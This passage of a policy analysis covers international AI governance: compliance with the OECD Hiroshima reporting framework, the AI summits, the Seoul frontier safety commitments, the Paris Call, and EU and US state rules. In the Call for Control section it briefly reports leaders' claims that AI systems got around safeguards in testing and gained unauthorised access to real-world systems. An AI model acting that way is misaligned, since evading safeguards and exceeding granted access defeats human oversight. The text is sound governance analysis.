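The other 35 pledges can still be met, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but in November it gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off. Still, half a year after the launch, fewer than four in ten of the organisations named had filed the reports they promised.

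Compliance with the annual duty to report has been similar. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had filed again by the end of November 2026. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs had not, although more than a year had passed since their first reports.

For the developers closest to the frontier, the OECD's list looks like this:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
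|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Filed |
| Microsoft | Filed | Filed |
| OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged, not filed |
| Cohere | Not filed | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Not filed | Pledged, not filed |
| Meta | Not filed | Not filed |
| xAI | Not filed | Not filed |

Three of the leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have reported twice, which is a respectable result for a voluntary system. But the G7 cannot compel Meta or xAI to take part, and it has no obvious way to include Chinese developers.

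Most of the growth came from elsewhere. Nine of the 31 organisations in the 2026 batch are French, while no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency, and French firms made up much of the list of pledges. Nine of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied came from Japan, where the process began. Japan's communications ministry has published a guide to the G7 framework that explains each question's purpose and how to approach it. Participation seems to depend a good deal on whether a company's government encourages it.

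### Whether one report saves work

Supporters hope that a company can describe its safety work once, in a form recognised in many countries, instead of explaining it separately to each government and customer. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the organisation's work, supports the framework partly because it favours rules that are interoperable across jurisdictions. Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethical AI at the software company Salesforce, made a similar argument in a July 2026 post on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She described fragmented regulation as the main hurdle to responsible AI adoption and called for a common framework and language. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, so the company has some interest in its success.

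The most concrete evidence comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit, which compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Ségerie and Salter reported the result in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Eighty per cent of the questions concern topics that the EU's rules also cover, and 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. About 46% of all questions therefore align at least partially. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report, but it has to write a fair amount from scratch.

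CeSIA's comparison shows that EU paperwork makes the voluntary report easier to write, but a developer that wrote the voluntary report first would still have to give the EU everything the law requires. The OECD warns participants that a report "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The framework therefore offers a shared vocabulary and some interoperability, but no recognition. Filing a Hiroshima report is additional work for a developer until a regulator agrees to accept it in place of part of the regulator's own form.

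Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations and described the results in an OECD post also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many companies said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and executive teams had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. Others used the report to reassure business customers or to show governments that they were ready for regulation. These benefits are plausible, but the researchers interviewed only organisations that had chosen to take part, and nobody measured the hours a report took or saved.

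Companies have objected to scoring the reports as a way to make them comparable. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly opposed it. They feared that scores would discourage companies from reporting and turn transparency into a contest. A summary of the first round on the OECD's website also said that ranking could penalise honesty, and described the reports as good-faith contributions.

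The argument has some merit for a small firm that admits a weakness when its competitors don't. It is less convincing for developers of frontier models, whose customers and regulators have good reasons to compare them. An unranked collection of reports also gives companies little reward for being careful. Bogen and colleagues similarly observe that good practices do less for a company's reputation if outsiders cannot see that they are better than a rival's, and that companies with gaps in their practices have reason to resist closer comparison.

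The OECD has addressed some criticisms better than others. After complaints about vague questions and mismatched answers, it introduced tick-boxes and separate roles, broadly in line with the mix of structured and open questions that Bogen and colleagues had recommended. They had also wanted organisations to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined and what the auditor found. The OECD still refuses to verify the content of reports. This is understandable, because it has no powers of inspection and its staff would need access to confidential models, but governments can hardly rely on a report that nobody has checked.

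Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they award contracts or funding. This would give companies a reason to take part without a new law, but also a reason to exaggerate. It would therefore work only if someone checked the reports.

Seventeen organisations joined the task force that helped the OECD design the framework, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had filed a report.

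### The Friends Group

The G7 also wanted support from non-members. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa recount in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By January 2026 it had 57 countries and one region. A related Partners' Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments apply the process and encourages developers to file reports.

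A government that joins the group declares its support for safe, secure and trustworthy AI but takes on no legal duty, so the membership figures are better evidence of goodwill than of policy change.

The G7 has also failed to make the reporting framework open to organisations from every country in the group that supports the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations could not file a report, or might not be able to, because their governments did not clearly meet any of the OECD's eligibility conditions. The 13 include Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, which has its own developers of large models. They also include Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because it is unclear whether the EU's adherence to the OECD recommendation covers companies there.

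The Friends Group announced an action plan in March 2026. In May, the G7's digital ministers welcomed the plan and the addition of more developing countries to the Friends Group, but they added no targets, funding or deadlines of their own.

### What the G7 did in 2026

Canada's 2025 presidency produced a blueprint for AI adoption by small firms and a work plan on AI and energy. France continued the work on adoption but gave security more weight. In the ministerial declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 put secure AI first among its priorities and acknowledged that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

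The ministers praised the revised reporting framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more coherent. Their new commitment in this area was to start discussions with the OECD and members of the international network of government AI institutes on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. They neither asked companies to file reports nor offered to accept those reports under their own laws.

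The same declaration has more concrete results on adoption. The ministers worked with the OECD to develop a tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI. They also endorsed a common vocabulary for degrees of "openness", since developers use the word for anything from publishing a model's parameters to releasing them along with its training data and code. The vocabulary could eventually matter for regulation, because some laws treat open models more leniently.

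The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. Their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to work with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies in response to the "rapid advancement" of frontier models. The officials were to assess what the models could mean for financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. Both initiatives concern the effects of frontier models and who may use them, so neither would make the rules for developers more alike.

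The digital ministers returned to AI security on 20 October. The "convergent" approach in the chair's statement applies only to how governments share information about risks. It does not commit them to similar rules, although the word sounds more ambitious than the "comparability" of May. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a meeting, and it usually carries less weight than a declaration that all the ministers have agreed.

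France had little time left to build on it before handing over the presidency, and the high-level group that 春夏冬 reported was still only an option. France and Canada could move faster outside the G7, because the November Paris declaration on AI safety and security did not need the other members' consent.

Data on how G7 governments act on their AI commitments is hard to find. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the commitments in leaders' texts and found that 47% of those made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, concerned digital matters. The share fell at Évian, largely because the leaders made many commitments on other subjects, though the group considered the digital ones more substantial than before. These figures show how much attention AI and other digital issues received, but they do not measure compliance. Compliance with many of the G7's AI commitments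 would be hard to score in any case, because a government can fulfil a promise to "welcome" an initiative or "initiate discussions" almost immediately.

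## The AI summits and the commitments made at them

The AI summits produced one set of commitments that outsiders can assess. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a fixed date, and researchers have since counted how many did so and examined the frameworks. The governments' declarations are much harder to assess, and over four summits they moved away from the severe risks that the first summit focused on.

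### From severe risks to adoption

| Summit | Main government texts | Who signed | Who did not | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No participant refused | An international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries | China | Company commitments; a plan for cooperation between government AI institutes |
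| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | About 60 countries, and the EU | United States, United Kingdom | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary platforms and guidelines; two company pledges |

Britain kept the first summit small. The governments at Bletchley Park, including those of the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or a loss of human control, and that they should study these risks together, but they took on no specific duties. They published their declaration on the first day, 1 November 2023, and only some of them took part in the leaders' session the next day, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026).

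Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit. The leaders' declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes the summits as a forum for "safety, innovation and inclusivity", so the agenda had already begun to widen. In an attached statement of intent, the leaders promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the network of government institutes that now runs joint tests.

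The ministers who met in Seoul the next day were more ambitious. Twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These thresholds would define when a model's capabilities, such as helping to build biological or chemical weapons, would be too dangerous without safeguards. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement. Shared thresholds would have been a real step towards harmonisation, because a developer could have tested its model against one level that many governments accepted. The ministers planned to work on proposals over the following months, but the next summit's declaration contained none.

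France renamed that summit the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for European AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "excised" from the programme. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or on companies' safety frameworks did so in hotels around the city.

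About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement on 11 February 2025, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The signatories included China, Germany and the two co-chairs, France and India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The US vice-president warned the summit against excessive regulation. A UK government spokesperson told reporters that the government found the text too vague on global governance and national security, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper.

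Critics had objected to the statement before anyone signed it. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft dated 30 January and quoted Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, who complained that it omitted the security risks of superintelligent systems. In the final version, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The companies' safety frameworks were due at this summit, but the governments did not ask which companies had delivered one.

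India's AI Impact Summit completed the shift in the summits' focus. Its declaration has seven themes, including skills, access to computing resources, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The word "risk" does not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They also took note of a charter on wider access to AI, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, and a network of scientific institutions.

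The official list of signatories in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) names 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) later reported 89 countries and the EU, probably because it counted all 89 entries on the official list as countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed, as did Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Agreement on that scale was possible because the declaration required almost nothing of its signatories.

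Companies also made two new pledges in New Delhi, neither of them about dangerous capabilities. According to Global Government Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments would have frontier developers and Indian firms gather evidence on how people use AI at work and help test models in under-represented languages.

The hosts' interests and the longer guest list explain much of this shift. Bletchley had 28 participating countries, while France expected more than 90. Most of those governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so access to models, computing power and skills matters more to them than the threshold at which a developer elsewhere should stop training. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* raises the possibility of an informal group of the most advanced AI nations, which could reach decisions faster. Unless it met alongside the summits, such a group would lose their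 main advantage over the G7, the participation of countries from every region.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from Switzerland's communications office, gives equal weight to AI's opportunities and its safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the event. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

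### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' scientific report has stayed focused on risk. Governments at Bletchley backed an international review of the evidence, first called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and now the International AI Safety Report. Its lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning. An interim version was presented at Seoul. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

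The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well the known safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. This helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence, but it also limits what the report can do for coordination. Scientists can estimate how much a model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen, but deciding how much help is intolerable is a political judgement. Ministers promised in Seoul to make that judgement together and have not done so.

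Governments also have no duty to respond to the findings. The organisers of the Paris summit put discussion of the newly published first full edition in "a back room", according to RUSI.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), along with the first 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. These companies come from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) signed later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government last added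 names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, less than nine months after the first companies signed. In the framework, a company would explain how it assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would also explain how it chooses safeguards, who inside the company is responsible, and how outsiders such as governments and academics take part.

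The core of the commitments is a set of thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. For instance, a company might decide not to accept a model that can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through making a known pathogen. It then tests how close each new model comes to that level. If a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers and security to prevent theft of the model, and then judge whether the remaining risk is back below the threshold.

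If no safeguards are good enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio singled out this promise for praise at the time.

The Seoul commitments are much stronger than the Hiroshima code, which leaves its limit of "substantial" risk undefined. Signatories had to state in advance the threshold at which they would stop, explain how they chose it, give examples, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed it. But each company still set its own threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its safeguards worked, taking advice from its home government only "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the promise by choosing a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach. The commitments made developers' documents more similar but did not bring their tolerance for risk closer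 together.

The signatories can change their approach as the science develops, provided that they tell the public and give reasons. They can withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm, but they are still meant to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report.

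### Who published a framework, and how good the frameworks are

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists six companies that broke their promise to publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. All three Chinese signatories are among the six, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In a study published in September 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline, the number of developers with a framework was still twelve.

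Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, also graded the twelve frameworks. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. One researcher scored each group from 0 to 100% and two others checked the scores for consistency. The median framework scored 18%.

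| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The absolute scores should be read with caution. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard from industries with decades of practice, and they graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks. The scores would therefore be too low for a company that does more than it publishes and too high for one that ignores its own framework. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. Some developer had already put each of those practices in writing, so it would be hard for the others to argue that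 they are impossible.

The companies scored lowest on what they had promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which falls well short of a commitment not to deploy. Several measured their own risk against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

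The gap between the best and the usual practice was widest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the role of internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to an executive in charge of risk.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) scored 16 companies on a different set of pledges, made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. These percentages are not directly comparable with SaferAI's because the criteria differ, but both studies found wide gaps between companies that had made the same promises.

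### Promises that changed afterwards

A company can also meet the deadline and weaken its framework later. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. Its draft had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. xAI also released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect.

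*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is a systematic search for such changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, or how firmly the company bound itself, as when "will" becomes "may". Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

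Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict reading, companies failed to identify 64% of material changes in their accounts. The figure was 30% on a lenient reading, which gives credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment affected. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

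Those figures depend on some debatable choices. When a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu's rules classed it as weakened, which raises the 75%. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 results and a sample of the rest. Repeat runs of the model agreed closely, but no second person coded the material independently. Even with a generous allowance for error, it is unlikely that most of the changes strengthened the frameworks.

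A company can weaken the wording of its framework without breaking its Seoul commitments, for example by dropping a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, as long as it explains the change. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit in five revisions of its framework, whereas xAI published no account of four revisions. xAI's silence seems hard to reconcile with the promise to be open about changes and the reasons for them.

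*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher on voluntary pledges by AI laboratories, including those from Seoul. It rates them as failing on four of six dimensions of governance, including accountability, while the EU's AI Act fails on none. The ratings are expert judgement rather than measurement. The pledges score low on accountability mainly because companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and Zhu's data confirm that they do. The frameworks matter more now than in 2024 because the EU's code of practice and a Californian law have since given them legal force.

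### The Call for Control

By autumn 2026, some leaders wanted to return to severe risks without waiting for the Geneva summit. On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that AI must remain under human control.

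They made three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can obtain trustworthy evaluations. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

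The last demand revives the idea of common thresholds from Seoul and adds a body to act on them, but the leaders only asked governments to "explore" it. The first demand is oddly worded because it asks companies for mandatory testing, which a legislature would have to impose, and the leaders did not promise to pass any laws.

The original signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. Canada and Germany were thus the only G7 states to sign, and the two countries with the most advanced AI developers did not. The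 British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

### The Paris Call

France hosted its own initiative seven weeks later. Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and on 9 November a first group signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, discussed earlier. The declaration builds explicitly on the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process and the Call for Control.

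Its more concrete promises are these:

- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate".
- Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
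- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

The repository could help interoperability the most. If developers and government institutes reported their tests in one format, a regulator could compare results from several countries, and a developer might not have to rewrite the same findings for each country. The signatories set no date for the repository and named nobody to run it.

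The signatories made weaker promises on incidents. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing information about serious ones, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not mention the OECD's definitions or its reporting form, which already exist for this purpose.

The shutdown promise also has a gap, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. Two of the signatories, Hugging Face and Mistral AI, distribute downloadable models. The developers acknowledged the danger of people removing such models' safeguards, and said it was important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models.

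The list of signatories changed within a day. On 10 November the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six that the Prime Minister of Canada had named the day before. It listed only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and left out civil society. The wording also differed slightly, as the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word absent from the Canadian version.

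The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Neither list includes xAI or Germany, which had signed the Call for Control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the Paris Call includes several of the most important developers but not their home government.

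Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French non-profit that compared the Hiroshima questionnaire with EU rules, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair. Nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep their word, and they face no penalty if they don't. A voluntary text could hardly impose fines, but it could have set a deadline, as the Seoul commitments did. Companies also promised in Seoul to stop if they could not bring a risk below their threshold, whereas in Paris they promised to have the means of stopping, without saying when they would use them.

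The Paris Call did not require signatories to have fulfilled their earlier commitments. Mistral AI, for example, had also signed in Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues found that it was one of six companies that had never published the framework they had promised.

Companies have since continued to sign new texts. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI were among the developers that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development" in early December 2026. Google had stayed out of the Paris Call a month earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

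## What the main jurisdictions require of general-purpose model developers

Companies that train general-purpose models have legal duties in the EU, California, South Korea and China, even if they ignore the pledges made in Seoul, Paris and at Dumfries House. Duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. Japan, the United Kingdom and the US federal government rely mostly on guidance and cooperation. The table shows the position for these companies in early December 2026, leaving out rules about particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine.

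| | Who is covered | Duties before release | Documents to publish or file | Incident deadline | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter tier above 10²⁵ FLOP | Copyright policy; in the stricter tier, notification, testing, risk reduction and security | Public summary of training data; technical documentation; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
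| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Assess catastrophic risks and follow the company's own framework | Public framework; public report on each new model; regular risk summaries for the state | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Much as in California | Much as in California | As in California, plus a disclosure filed with the financial regulator | 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
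| Illinois | Much as in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California, plus audit results | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Fines, higher for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk management over the system's whole life | Results filed with the science ministry | No fixed number of days | Up to 30 million won, after defying an order | 22 January 2026; fines largely deferred |
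| China | Generative services offered to the public; no compute threshold | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | Filing with the internet regulator; labels on output | No single deadline for AI | Orders, suspension, fines under other laws | 15 August 2023; labels from 1 September 2025 |
| Japan | Companies that develop or use AI | None specific to models | None specific to models | None | None | 2025 |
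| US federal | Developers that take part | Government access up to 30 days before release | No public list | None public | None | June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to models | None specific to models | None specific to models | None specific to models | Existing law only | Not applicable |

### The European Union

The EU sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, and almost all such models on the European market fall into at least the lower one. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested a cut-off of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language, images or video, a thousandth of the threshold in California's law. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they built and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also provide information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for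 complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data on an official template. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can try to convince the Commission that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. Developers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic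 risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the EU added a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. A company that has signed the safety and security chapter works through roughly these steps:

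1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and says which of them it will accept.
2. It tests the model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.
3. It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
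4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. After release, it reports serious incidents within two days if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

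Most of this paperwork goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European customer may therefore learn more about an American model from the disclosures California requires than from those the EU requires.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

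In July 2026 a law called the Digital Omnibus amended the Act but gave these developers little relief. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, says the delays are 16 months for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, so they remained in place, as did the 10²⁵ threshold.

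CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that one amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group makes both. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model can therefore expect to answer mainly to one European authority for both.

### California, New York and Illinois

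California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

*California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The EU's list of systemic risks is wider and includes large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

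A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

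A start-up that trained a model above the threshold but earned only $100 million would have far fewer duties. It would have to publish a basic report about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so there is little means of enforcing even these duties.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but sets no limit on the risk that a framework may accept. A company that writes that it "may consider" a measure is less likely to be fined than one that writes that it "will" take it, so the state could punish the more candid company.

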